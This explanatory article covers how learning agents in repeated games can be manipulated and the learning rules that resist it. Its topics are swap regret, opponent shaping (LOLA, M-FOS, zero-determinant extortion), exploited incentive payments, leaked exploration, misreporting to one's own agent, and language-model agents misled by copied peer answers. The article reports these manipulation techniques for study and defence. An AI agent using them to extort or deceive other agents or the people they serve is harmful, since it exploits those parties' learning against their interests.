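### Why hardness offers little protection

The hardness results give a learner little protection, because they are about finding a plan that is close to the best one, and a manipulator only needs a plan that beats honest play. In the three-column game, the manipulator can beat honest play by playing one row for half the game and the other row for the rest.

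The shortfall that the results show to be unavoidable can also be small. In Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's proof, it is at most about 0.02 per round when the manipulator's payoffs range from 0 to 1. A manipulator that falls slightly further short of the best plan might still make a large profit.

The results are also worst-case, so they show only that some games are hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis construct games whose payoffs must be exact and whose number of actions grows with the length of the game. They don't know how much random variation in the payoffs would make planning easy again. Most real negotiations and auctions don't resemble these games, and a learner usually can't tell whether its own game is one of the hard ones. A manipulator that designs the game, such as a seller setting the rules of an auction, can choose an easy one.

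## Learning rules that limit what a manipulator can gain

The Up-then-Down plan works because the learner's totals are out of date. A learner can defeat the plan by keeping a separate record for each of its actions, which keeps its swap regret low. If its swap regret shrinks to zero, a manipulator can't exploit the learner indefinitely.

### What swap regret counts

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) uses rock-paper-scissors to show how swap regret differs from ordinary regret. Suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Over 300 rounds, the learner plays each option 100 times, and its opponent happens to match its choice every round.

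| Both play | Learner earns | Always rock | Always paper | Always scissors | Best replacement for each option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, 100 rounds | 0 | 0 | 100 | −100 | 100 (paper) |
| Paper, 100 rounds | 0 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 (scissors) |
| Scissors, 100 rounds | 0 | 100 | −100 | 0 | 100 (rock) |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

No single option would have earned more than 0, so the learner's ordinary regret is zero. But it could have won every round by replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. Its average swap regret is therefore 1 point per round:

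$$\text{SwapRegret}_T = \frac{1}{T}\max_f \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(f(a_t)) - u_t(a_t)\right]$$

Here f is a rule that assigns one substitute to each action. Ordinary regret uses only the rules that replace every action with the same one, so swap regret is always at least as large as ordinary regret.

When a learner has only two actions, the only other rule that changes its play is to swap them. Deng and colleagues point out that the gain from swapping is the sum of the gains from always playing one action and always playing the other. If ordinary regret is small, neither of those gains can be large, so their sum can't be large either. This is why a no-regret learner with only two actions was already safe.

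### One learner for each action

In 2007, Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret rule into one with vanishing swap regret. Hartline describes their construction as a form of delegation. The learner runs a separate copy of an ordinary rule, such as multiplicative weights, for each of its actions. In every round:

1. Each copy recommends a mixture of actions.
2. The learner chooses how likely it is to consult each copy, so that it plays every action with the same probability as it consults that action's copy.
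3. It draws a copy at random with these probabilities and plays an action from that copy's mixture.
4. It gives each copy the payoffs of all the actions, multiplied by the probability of consulting that copy.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B. A's copy recommends A 90% of the time, and B's copy recommends A 30% of the time. If the learner consults A's copy with probability 0.75, it plays A with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, as step 2 requires. Consultation probabilities that meet this requirement always exist.

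Step 2 scores each copy on the rounds in which the learner played that copy's action. For example, the advice from the copy for rock is guaranteed to have earned nearly as much in those rounds as any single substitute for rock would have. Adding up these guarantees shows that the learner earned nearly as much in total as it would have under any replacement rule. If each of k copies has an average regret of at most r, the learner's swap regret is at most kr.

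Hartline also gives a tighter bound of 2h√(k ln k / T), where h is again the range of the learner's payoffs. For three actions whose payoffs span 2 points, this is 0.23 after 1,000 rounds and 0.023 after 100,000. The corresponding bounds on ordinary regret are 0.13 and 0.013, so the extra protection requires about three times as many rounds to reach the same bound.

### Why no schedule beats open play for long

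Deng and colleagues proved that a manipulator can't average more than the Stackelberg value V in the long run against such a learner. To prove this, they first group the rounds by the learner's action.

Suppose the learner played a certain column in 300 rounds, and the manipulator played Up in 60% of them. If that column was the learner's best reply to a 60–40 mixture, the manipulator could have announced the mixture and received the same reply. V is by definition the most the manipulator can earn per round by announcing a mixture, so it earned at most V on average in those 300 rounds. The same is true of every other column, so the manipulator earned at most V per round on average over the whole game.

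In practice, swap regret is small but not exactly zero. If column b falls short of the best reply by ρ_b on average in the rounds where the learner played it, Hartline shows that the manipulator earned at most V + Cρ_b in those rounds. The constant C depends on the game but not on its length. If β_b is the share of rounds in which the learner played b, the manipulator's overall average is at most

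$$\sum_b \beta_b\,(V + C\rho_b) = V + C \times \text{SwapRegret}_T$$

The argument doesn't depend on the order of the rounds, so it covers every schedule, including those that react to the learner's moves. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) add in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that the reverse also holds, so any no-regret rule that can't be manipulated must have vanishing swap regret.

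In the three-column game, a learner with separate records again plays Left for the first 550 rounds and then tries Right. The copy for Right has no earlier rounds in its record. After one round of Down, that record has −1 for Left, 1 for Mid and 0 for Right, so the learner moves to Mid and stays there. The manipulator earns 2 in round 551 and loses 2 in each of the remaining 449 rounds. It ends with −896, compared with 900 in the earlier example.

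This calculation again assumes a learner that always follows the highest total. If the copies use multiplicative weights instead, the proof still limits the manipulator's gain. V is 0 in this game and C is 2, because Right can be within ρ of the best reply only if the manipulator plays Up at least (1 − ρ)/2 of the time. Over 100,000 rounds, the manipulator can therefore earn at most about 4,600, compared with nearly 80,000 against ordinary multiplicative weights. The proof offers little reassurance in a short game, because the limit over 1,000 rounds is about 460, more than the 260 that the plan earned against ordinary multiplicative weights.

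### When protection comes slowly or is worth little

Hartline gives a game in which C is much larger. The manipulator's payoff comes first in each cell, and e is again small.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, e |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right whenever there is any chance of Up. But if the manipulator plays Up and the learner plays Left, the learner loses only e while the manipulator gains 1. With e = 0.01, an average swap regret of 0.01 is enough for the manipulator to earn 1 in every round. Such a small loss also gives the learner little to learn from. If it is set up for payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound on its swap regret doesn't fall below 0.01 until about round 55,000.

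Limiting the manipulator's gain doesn't guarantee the learner a good payoff either. If an item is always worth 2 to a buyer, a seller can openly charge just under 2. A buyer with no swap regret will learn to accept, which leaves the seller with almost the entire value. In the long run, a no-regret learner can count only on its *zero-sum value*, the most it could secure against an opponent whose sole aim was to hurt it, and no learning rule can guarantee more.

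In the three-column game, the learner gains little from protecting itself. It got 0 under the Up-then-Down plan. Against a learner with no swap regret, the manipulator can get at most about 0, either by always playing Up, which gives the learner 100, or by openly playing each row half the time, which gives the learner 0. Keeping better records therefore lowers the manipulator's payoff by 900 but raises the learner's by at most 100.

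### Buyers whose valuations vary

Swap regret needs a stronger definition when the learner has private information. For example, the seller who gave an item away for 800 rounds and then charged 10 earned 450 more than any fixed price would have earned. Yet the buyer's swap regret was almost zero if we calculate it separately for high-value and low-value rounds. The buyer broke even in the high-value rounds and lost only 5 in the low-value ones, so never buying would have been hardly any better.

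The loss appears when we treat the buyer's whole plan as its action. If high-value and low-value rounds alternate, the buyer follows the plan "always buy" for 890 rounds and "buy only at high value" for the last 110. In those 110 rounds, it makes 55 purchases and loses 8 on each. Replacing the second plan with "never buy" would have saved 440, almost as much as the seller's extra revenue of 450.

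However, comparing whole plans quickly becomes impractical. A buyer with ten possible valuations has 1,024 plans, and one with twenty has more than a million, too many to run a copy of the rule for each. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also explain that the measure becomes ambiguous when the learner randomises. If a buyer takes the item half the time at each of two valuations, this could be an equal mixture of "always buy" and "never buy", or of "buy only at high value" and "buy only at low value". Replacing "always buy" with "never buy" stops all purchases under the first description but changes nothing under the second.

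According to their account, Mansour and colleagues proposed in 2022 using whichever description gives the learner the lowest regret. A learner that keeps this regret small can't be manipulated. Rubinstein and Zhao showed in 2024 that keeping it small is also necessary to prevent manipulation in games with private information, but their proof may need to give the manipulator many more actions than the original game does.

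Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' measure, *profile swap regret*, doesn't need a list of plans. It starts from a table of how often, on average, each of the learner's choices at each valuation coincided with each of the manipulator's actions. One then splits the table into parts in which both sides play a fixed mixture. The learner's regret in each part is how much more it would have gained from the best reply to the manipulator's mixture. Profile swap regret is the lowest total regret that any such split gives.

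If the total is zero, the same averages could have come from a manipulator that openly announced one mixture after another and received a best reply each time. It can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in any part, so the earlier proof applies again. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that some opponent can manipulate any rule whose profile swap regret doesn't vanish. Their results extend to games with several stages, such as poker and bargaining.

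Calculating profile swap regret is NP-hard, even from a complete record of the game. But a learner can keep it low with a reasonable amount of computation by steering the table of averages towards tables with no profile swap regret. The manipulator's total gain over open play then grows only with √T. Learning rules that do this were the first known efficient ones with this guarantee.

### Rules that no other rule improves on

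A company that has to publish its learning rule may face many opponents whose aims it doesn't know. Each can study the rule and choose the moves that suit it best. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* examines which rules are worth publishing in this position. One rule *Pareto-dominates* another if the learner using it does at least as well against every possible opponent, and better in the long run against some. A rule is *Pareto-optimal* if no other rule Pareto-dominates it.

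Multiplicative weights fails this test in some games. So does the wider family of *follow-the-regularised-leader* rules, which choose actions by their totals but add a penalty that makes the choice less abrupt. The paper's example gives the learner three options, while the opponent plays Yes or No. These are the learner's payoffs:

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| C | 1/2 | −1/2 |

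Suppose the opponent plays Yes two-thirds of the time for 600 rounds and then only No for another 600. A learner that relies on past averages plays C in the first half and gains 100. In the second half, its averages lead it to play B, and it loses 100 against No. It ends with 0, its zero-sum value, although it could have avoided that loss by playing A instead of B.

The average outcomes that an opponent can bring about form a menu, from which it picks the one it likes best. In this example, the learner would do better to publish a rule that removes this outcome from the menu. An opponent who wanted it would then have to pick something else, which can't leave the learner worse off. The learner can't remove every outcome that gives it 0, because an opponent can always play a fixed mixture and wait for the learner's best reply. Rules with no swap regret offer only outcomes in which the learner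 replies best to a fixed mixture, and combinations of those outcomes. The paper proves that all such rules are Pareto-optimal.

But infinitely many other rules pass the test. In typical games, one of them always plays the learner's part of the outcome that is best for the learner, whatever the opponent does, which can lead to very high regret. A rule with no swap regret also doesn't always do better than multiplicative weights. In many games, a different rule dominates a follow-the-regularised-leader rule.

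### When being manipulable helps the learner

A learner can benefit from letting its opponent earn more than the Stackelberg value. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Betraying earns more whatever the other side does, so a no-regret learner learns to betray, and its opponent can then do no better than betray too. Over 1,000 rounds, each earns about 1,000, compared with the 3,000 each would earn if both cooperated throughout.

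Now suppose the learner cooperates until its opponent betrays it, then betrays for the rest of the game. The opponent's best response is to cooperate until the last round, so both earn about 3,000. By Hartline's definition this learner is manipulable, because the opponent earns more than the Stackelberg value of 1 per round. The learner also has high regret, because constant betrayal would have earned it 5 per round against the same moves. That comparison is misleading because the opponent would not have kept cooperating.

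A no-regret learner can gain from being manipulable. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work on contracts in which an employer and a worker both do better when the worker uses a manipulable no-regret rule. They suggest that a learner with some idea of what its opponent wants should start from a rule with no swap regret and add outcomes to the menu. The two sides follow an agreed schedule of moves, and the learner returns to the original rule if the opponent departs from it. The result remains Pareto-optimal if each added outcome leaves the learner without ordinary regret and gives the learner more than its zero-sum value.

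### Opponents with unknown aims

This approach becomes more precise if the learner knows how likely each kind of opponent is. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024), the learner has a list of possible opponents, each with its own payoffs and a known probability. The paper gives an efficient way to find the no-regret rule that earns the learner the most on average in a long game. Under this rule, the learner offers each kind of opponent an outcome and falls back on a rule with no swap regret if the opponent deviates.

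Without the no-regret requirement, the learner might do better, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the best rule is harder to find. The general method for finding it is fast only when the game is small or there are few kinds of opponent. There is an efficient rule for a learner that aims to do as well as possible against the worst opponent on the list. It starts with an optimistic target and lowers it whenever the game shows it is out of reach.

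A learner with a limited budget, such as an advertiser bidding in auctions, requires a different benchmark. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) presents a learning rule for this case and proves that a manipulator's total gain beyond a budgeted version of the Stackelberg value grows no faster than √T. The learner also adapts if its opponent switches from one fixed mixture of actions to another, even if it doesn't know when the switch will come.

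A manipulator may also be uncertain which rule a learner is using. Ahmadi and colleagues note that it could identify the rule by making moves to which the possible rules respond differently, but that this may take many repetitions if the learner randomises. Identifying the rule is of little use against learners with no swap regret, because all no-swap-regret rules offer essentially the same menu in the long run. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) likewise treats the Stackelberg strategy as the best response to such learners.

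The manipulator still has to find that strategy, which depends on the learner's payoffs. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) studies a manipulator that doesn't know these payoffs and faces a learner that relies on past averages. The manipulator changes its mixture slightly, watches how the learner responds, and looks for the points where the learner switches actions. This leads it to a strategy that small changes can't improve much, though a very different one might earn more.

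## Agents that steer one another's learning

A manipulator that changes its mixture slightly and watches how the learner responds already treats the other side's learning as something it can steer. *Opponent shaping* builds this into an agent's learning rule, so that the agent chooses its actions partly for how they will affect the other agent's learning and later behaviour. Shaping isn't always harmful, since teachers and trading partners do much the same. The same method can lead two selfish programs to cooperate or let one extort the other.

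### Looking one learning step ahead

A typical learning program has a policy controlled by adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. After each batch of games, it estimates the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change in θ would raise its payoff fastest, and adjusts θ in that direction. A *naive learner* does this as if the other agent's policy were fixed.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a rule known as LOLA that drops this assumption. A LOLA agent asks how well it would do after the other agent's next learning step, and takes into account that its own parameters influence that step. If V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected payoffs, agent 1 updates its parameters by

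$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\left[\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_1} + \eta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_2}\,\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial \theta_1\,\partial \theta_2}\right]$$

Here δ is agent 1's step size and η is agent 2's. The first term is the naive learner's gradient. The second multiplies how much agent 2's policy affects agent 1's return by how much agent 1 can change the direction in which agent 2 learns.

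### How the extra term produces cooperation

In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Foerster and colleagues use, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

A simplified example, not taken from the LOLA paper, shows what LOLA does in the repeated game. Agent 1 cooperates with probability r if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and with probability s if agent 2 defected. Agent 2 is a naive learner that cooperates with probability y in every round. Over a long game, agent 2's gradient is 2(r − s) − 1, so it learns to cooperate only if r exceeds s by more than one half.

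Suppose all three probabilities start at 0.5, with δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5. A naive agent 1 would find that cooperating lowers its score whatever happened before. It would lower both r and s, and the two agents would end up defecting.

For LOLA, the first term is −0.5 for both r and s, but the second is +2 for r and −2 for s. Agent 1 therefore raises r to 0.65 and lowers s to 0.25. Agent 2 stops cooperating at first because the difference between r and s is still too small for agent 2 to benefit from cooperating. By the second update the difference exceeds one half, and agent 2 then starts to cooperate again. After five updates, r = 1, s = 0 and y = 1. Agent 1 is playing *tit-for-tat* (copying the other player's last move), and both agents earn −1 per round.

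Foerster and colleagues gave both agents policies that depend on both players' last moves. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners earned an average reward of −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. The LOLA agents played in line with tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When they had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, their average reward fell to −1.17 and their rate of tit-for-tat play to 66%. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the appearance of tit-for-tat surprised the researchers.

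LOLA normally needs access to the other agent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates those parameters from the other agent's observed behaviour. They used a game in which taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins collected by LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters were their own colour, compared with about 60% for LOLA agents that had to estimate them.

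### From reciprocity to extortion

The update rule does not favour a fair outcome. If agent 2's step size in the example is 0.4 instead of 0.5, agent 1 settles at r = 0.75. Agent 2 still cooperates in every round, but agent 1 cooperates only three times in four, so agent 1 earns −0.75 and agent 2 earns −1.5.

A deliberate extortioner can go further by setting r to 0.6 and s to 0. Agent 2 then earns −1.8 if it always cooperates and −2 if it always defects, so it learns to cooperate, and agent 1 then earns −0.6. Compared with mutual defection, agent 1 gains seven times as much as agent 2. This is *zero-determinant extortion*, a family of strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. These strategies fix the ratio between the two players' gains however the victim plays.

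In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained a program, M-FOS, that found such strategies by itself. M-FOS treats a whole batch of games as one move in a larger game. Between batches, the opponent updates its policy by its own rule and M-FOS picks a new policy. M-FOS learns by trial and error which sequence of policies earns the most reward over 100 opponent updates, whereas LOLA accounts for only one update. It doesn't require the opponent's learning rule, although in these small games it receives the opponent's current policy.

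| Opponent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | M-FOS earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Learner that starts close to tit-for-tat | −0.67 | −1.86 |
| Another M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner earned less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting, so a fixed extortion strategy can't explain the result. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between something like extortion and plain defection. The learner updated in small steps, so it always lagged behind these changes.

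Reacting faster gave only limited protection. Lu and colleagues also tried an opponent that saw M-FOS's next policy and chose the best reply to it. M-FOS still earned −0.71, because cooperating is the best reply to extortion. The opponent could escape only by giving up some immediate reward to punish M-FOS until it changed its policy.

For each opponent, the table shows the result from the better of two training methods. One method exploited LOLA, but the other reached only mutual cooperation with it, with scores of −1.03 and −1.02.

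A no-regret learner could not average −2.14 in the long run, because always defecting would have earned it at least −2. But such a learner ends up defecting, as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. The naive learner accounts for its partner's reactions to its choices, so a shaper can teach it to cooperate but can also extort it.

### When both sides shape

Foerster and colleagues found that both agents had a reason to adopt LOLA. Two naive learners each earned −1.99. When one agent used LOLA, it earned −1.28 and the naive learner earned −1.54. When both used LOLA, each earned −1.04. An agent that looked one level deeper, by assuming that its opponent used LOLA, earned only −1.17 against a LOLA agent.

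But each LOLA agent still assumes that the other is naive, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1, but if neither swerves, both lose 100. In Lu and colleagues' tests, LOLA earned 0.94 against a naive learner by committing to go straight. When two LOLA agents played each other, both did this and averaged −85.96.

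Between LOLA and M-FOS, the advantage went to whichever agent committed first. When M-FOS started from a random policy, LOLA's aggression worked even against it, and LOLA earned 0.87 while M-FOS earned −0.94. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its first policy too, M-FOS earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5.

Two M-FOS agents almost always avoided crashing, with an average of −0.01. Lu and colleagues first trained them against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents, because learning together from a random start is unstable. Other researchers have modified LOLA. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA removes LOLA's false assumption that the other agent is naive, while SOS blends LOLA with a more stable rule and has strong guarantees that learning will converge.

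### Agents that pay one another

Some learning agents can reward others to encourage particular behaviour. The recipient adds this to its ordinary reward and learns from the total. In the most successful version that Chelărescu reviews, the amount given is deducted from the giver's own reward. Such incentives help groups avoid exhausting a shared resource, and they work without a central authority.

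His review argues that this direct access to another agent's learning makes manipulation easier. In *Harvest*, agents collect apples that regrow more slowly when few are left nearby. Hypothetically, an agent with an unlimited budget could pay the others not to explore, then keep most of the apples. Much of the review's evidence consists of warnings by researchers who built such systems. A related finding is that agents trained with a guilt-like penalty for unequal rewards can be exploited by agents without one. The review suggests letting agents refuse payments from givers with a bad reputation, or punish those who gain unfairly, though punishment requires them to tell deception from honest success.

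In *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) tested a simple form of refusal using a game called *Escape Room*. One agent must lose 1 point by pulling a lever before the other can leave through a door and collect a reward. An agent that moves when nobody pulls the lever also loses 1 point. When Chelărescu reduced the reward at the door from 10 to 1.1, agents that learned independently stayed where they were and earned 0.

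Agents that could pay each other did cooperate, but one stopped paying and ended up collecting the whole reward, while the other kept pulling the lever at a loss. Chelărescu measures exploitation by how much more an agent would have earned by learning independently, about 1 in this case.

His remedy gives each agent an extra action that rejects incoming payments, although the giver still loses what it offered. This stopped the exploitation but also the cooperation, and both agents stayed put. The game is a hard test because cooperation creates a surplus of only 0.1, so a fair payment has to lie between 1 and 1.1, a narrow range for two learning agents to find. Rejecting payments also doesn't address the original problem. The harm came after the payments had stopped, so the exploited agent needed to stop pulling the lever once nobody paid for it.

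The measure also depends heavily on what independent agents would do. With the original reward of 10, they both rush to the door and lose 1 each, so an agent that pulls the lever, loses 1 and gets nothing in return doesn't count as exploited.

An agent can also lose out by paying too much, and the option to reject payments can't protect it. In *Cleanup*, one agent has to clean a river so that apples can grow for the other to collect. The collector paid the cleaner and lost about 60, while the cleaner earned about 100. Independent agents earned about 5 each. Whenever the collector tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped cooperating.

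### When exploration leaks

Many learners don't know their gradient, so they move slightly up or down at random, observe the cost, and gradually favour the direction that lowers it. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) shows that another agent can bias this process if it can see something correlated with the random moves. That agent doesn't have to give the learner bad advice, as in the shared bandit, or falsify the costs the learner observes.

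Suppose two companies use the same computing service, which gets more expensive to use as it becomes congested. This is one half of Tang and colleagues' two-resource example, without a small penalty for heavy use. If the companies use amounts x₁ and x₂, their costs are

$$J_1 = x_1^2 + x_1x_2 - 4x_1, \qquad J_2 = x_2^2 + x_1x_2 - 6x_2$$

Negative costs are benefits. If both companies explore independently, they settle near x₁ = 0.67 and x₂ = 2.67, where neither can lower its cost by changing its own use.

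Now suppose company 2 often detects whether company 1 is trying a slightly higher or lower amount, and moves in the same direction. Whenever company 1 tries using more, it also meets more congestion and attributes the whole increase in cost to its own change. Its average estimate of the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_1} + c\,\Gamma\,\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_2}$$

Γ measures how strongly the leaked signal follows company 1's random moves, and c measures how strongly company 2 reacts to it. In Tang and colleagues' simulation, company 2 intercepts the signal 75% of the time, so Γ is 0.75, and company 2 sets c to 0.8. At the honest resting point, the true gradient is zero, but company 1 estimates it at 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.67 = 0.4. Company 1 therefore cuts its use to about 0.48, and company 2 expands to about 2.76.

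With both resources included, the deception lowers company 2's cost by about 1.15, from −8.1 to −9.3. The positions Tang and colleagues report imply that company 1's cost rises by about 0.8. The bias remains even if the intercepted signal is noisy or the random moves are made smaller. Company 2 can shift the outcome further by reacting more strongly, but beyond a certain point Tang and colleagues can no longer guarantee that the two companies will settle.

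Keeping exploration private removes this bias, because Γ is then zero. Tang and colleagues tested three ways to do this over 300 simulated runs. In the first, company 2 received the signal one round late. In the second, after the leak, company 1 privately flipped the direction of its move half the time, and in the third it privately drew a new random move. All three returned the companies to near the honest resting point. The last two work only if company 2 can't see the flip or the new draw.

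### Misreporting to one's own agent

A user can also shape a rival's learning through the instructions they give their own software. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who enter their costs or preferences into no-regret agents that then play for them. Telling the agent the truth may not be the user's best choice, even though the agent tries to do its best for the user.

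In one example, two firms sell the same product, which costs each of them 1/2 per unit to make. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each firm's agent learns how much to produce.

| Cost reported by firm 1 | Cost reported by firm 2 | Quantities | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (true) | 1/2 (true) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 | 1/2 (true) | 1/4 and 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
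| 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

When firm 1 understates its cost, its agent produces too much. Firm 2's agent learns to produce less in response, and firm 1 gains more from this than it loses by overproducing. But firm 2 has the same incentive to understate its cost. When both report a cost of 2/5, neither can gain by changing its report, and both earn less than if they had told the truth. Customers benefit because the price falls from 2/3 to 3/5.

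In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, misreporting instead leads the agents to an outcome that both users prefer. In games similar to matching pennies, each user can gain by being the only one to misreport, but once both have settled on their best reports, they earn exactly what they would have earned by reporting truthfully. Kolumbus and Nisan also report, from a companion paper, that users gain by misreporting to their bidding agents in a second-price auction but do better to report the truth in a first-price auction. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and people normally do best to bid their true value.

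These manipulations would be hard to detect from the agents' behaviour because each agent honestly pursues the goal it was given. Checking the reported costs might work better, but they are usually private.

### Where influence becomes manipulation

The same calculation produces both tit-for-tat and extortion, so the technique alone can't determine whether shaping counts as manipulation. One possible test, suggested by Chelărescu's measure, is whether the other agent ends up worse off than if it had learned independently. Another, suggested by Ahmadi and colleagues' definition of deception, is whether the strategy would still work if the shaper announced it.

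Tit-for-tat passes both tests. M-FOS's treatment of the naive learner fails both, because the learner earns −2.14, less than the −1.98 that naive learners earn against each other, and because M-FOS relies on changes that the learner doesn't anticipate. Leaked exploration also fails both, because company 1's costs rise and it could easily protect itself if it knew about the leak.

Fixed extortion is harder to judge because the objection to it is that it divides the gains unfairly, which neither test measures. The victim earns −1.8 instead of −2, and announcing the extortion would only help the victim learn sooner that it does better by cooperating.

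The firm that misreports its cost fails the first test but passes the second. It could have openly committed to producing 1/4, and its rival would still have produced 1/8. The firm's profit of 1/32 equals its Stackelberg value, so it gains nothing from secrecy, but its rival's profit falls by more than 40%. A defence against deception wouldn't help the rival, because the harm comes from the firm's ability to commit.

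### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes itself as the first study of whether language-model agents can shape one another. LOLA would be difficult to apply to these agents because it requires computing gradients through a training step of a very large model that usually belongs to someone else. M-FOS avoids this, which is why *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) presents it as a security case study. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* introduces a similar method, ShapeLLM, which gives the shaping agent the information it needs in structured prompts.

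The study trained one agent to alter how its partner learned, and reports that language-model agents can influence each other's learning through interaction alone. As in the simpler games, this influence can lead to cooperation as well as exploitation. The partner must still be learning, so a model with fixed parameters and no memory of earlier games can't be shaped this way, although other agents' messages may still sway its answers within a conversation.

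## Language-model agents that read one another's answers

In a multi-agent *debate*, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. In other systems, one agent reads the answers of several others and makes the final decision. Developers hope the group will catch mistakes that a single model would miss. An agent that reads "three others chose B" is much like a customer who sees three purchases, because it learns what the others concluded but not what evidence they had.

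A customer in the cascade model applies Bayes' rule with known probabilities, but a language model usually has no explicit rule for weighing other agents' answers. Those answers become part of its *context*, the text it reads before replying, and don't change its parameters. How much weight it gives them depends on its training, and researchers can only find this out by testing it. They can usefully compare it with a well-calibrated agent, whose degree of belief matches how often it is right.

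### What three agreeing peers are worth

Suppose a question has two possible answers. An agent that is right 80% of the time answers A, and three peers that are each right 70% of the time all answer B. The agent's own answer favours A by 4 to 1, while each peer's answer favours B by 7 to 3. If all four make their mistakes independently, the peers' ratios multiply to 12.7 to 1. Dividing by 4 gives odds of 3.2 to 1 in favour of B, or a 76% chance that B is right, so the agent should switch to B.

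If two of the peers copied the third, the three answers provide only as much evidence as one. The probability of B is then 37%, so the agent should keep its answer.

Most peers fall somewhere in between. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model in which the peers are all right or all wrong together with probability ρ, and otherwise independent. In the example, the likelihood ratio of their agreement is

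$$\frac{0.7\rho + 0.343(1-\rho)}{0.3\rho + 0.027(1-\rho)}$$

where 0.343 and 0.027 are the probabilities that three independent peers are all right or all wrong.

| Chance that the peers share one result (ρ) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 76% |
| 10% | 7.0 | 64% |
| 32% | 4.0 | 50% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 44% |
| 100% | 2.3 | 37% |

The agent should therefore switch only if ρ is below about 32%. Language models can easily exceed this. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that models from the same provider make correlated errors, and that more capable models do too, even when their architectures differ. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined copies of a model that had to interpret a teammate in the card game *Hanabi*. Some teammates are harder to read than others, and this alone would make joint errors 3.8 to 11.2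 times as common as they would be if the copies erred independently. For the three peers above, a ratio of 3.8 corresponds to a ρ of about 28%, and a ratio of 11.2 corresponds to complete copying.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes *correlation neglect*, the mistake of treating dependent sources as independent. A manipulator can easily exploit this mistake by adding copies of an answer. An agent that made it would switch to B after seeing two copies of that answer, and ten copies would raise its belief in B to 99.9%. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated many reports that all came from one piece of evidence. A learner that assumed the reports were independent became more overconfident with each one, while a learner that allowed for their common origin stayed calibrated. But with real language models, the simplest version of this correction failed and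 needed refining.

### Wrong peers and right peers

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then saw the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons, and answered again. The peers either all chose the right answer, all chose the same wrong answer, or split, with three choosing the right answer and the other three each choosing a different wrong one.

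| Model | Right answers overturned, mixed panel | Right answers overturned, all peers wrong | Wrong answers repaired, mixed panel | Wrong answers repaired, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 96% | 56% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 80% | 44% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 61% | 24% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 18% | 3% | 5% |
| All four | 16% | 63% | 33% | 52% |

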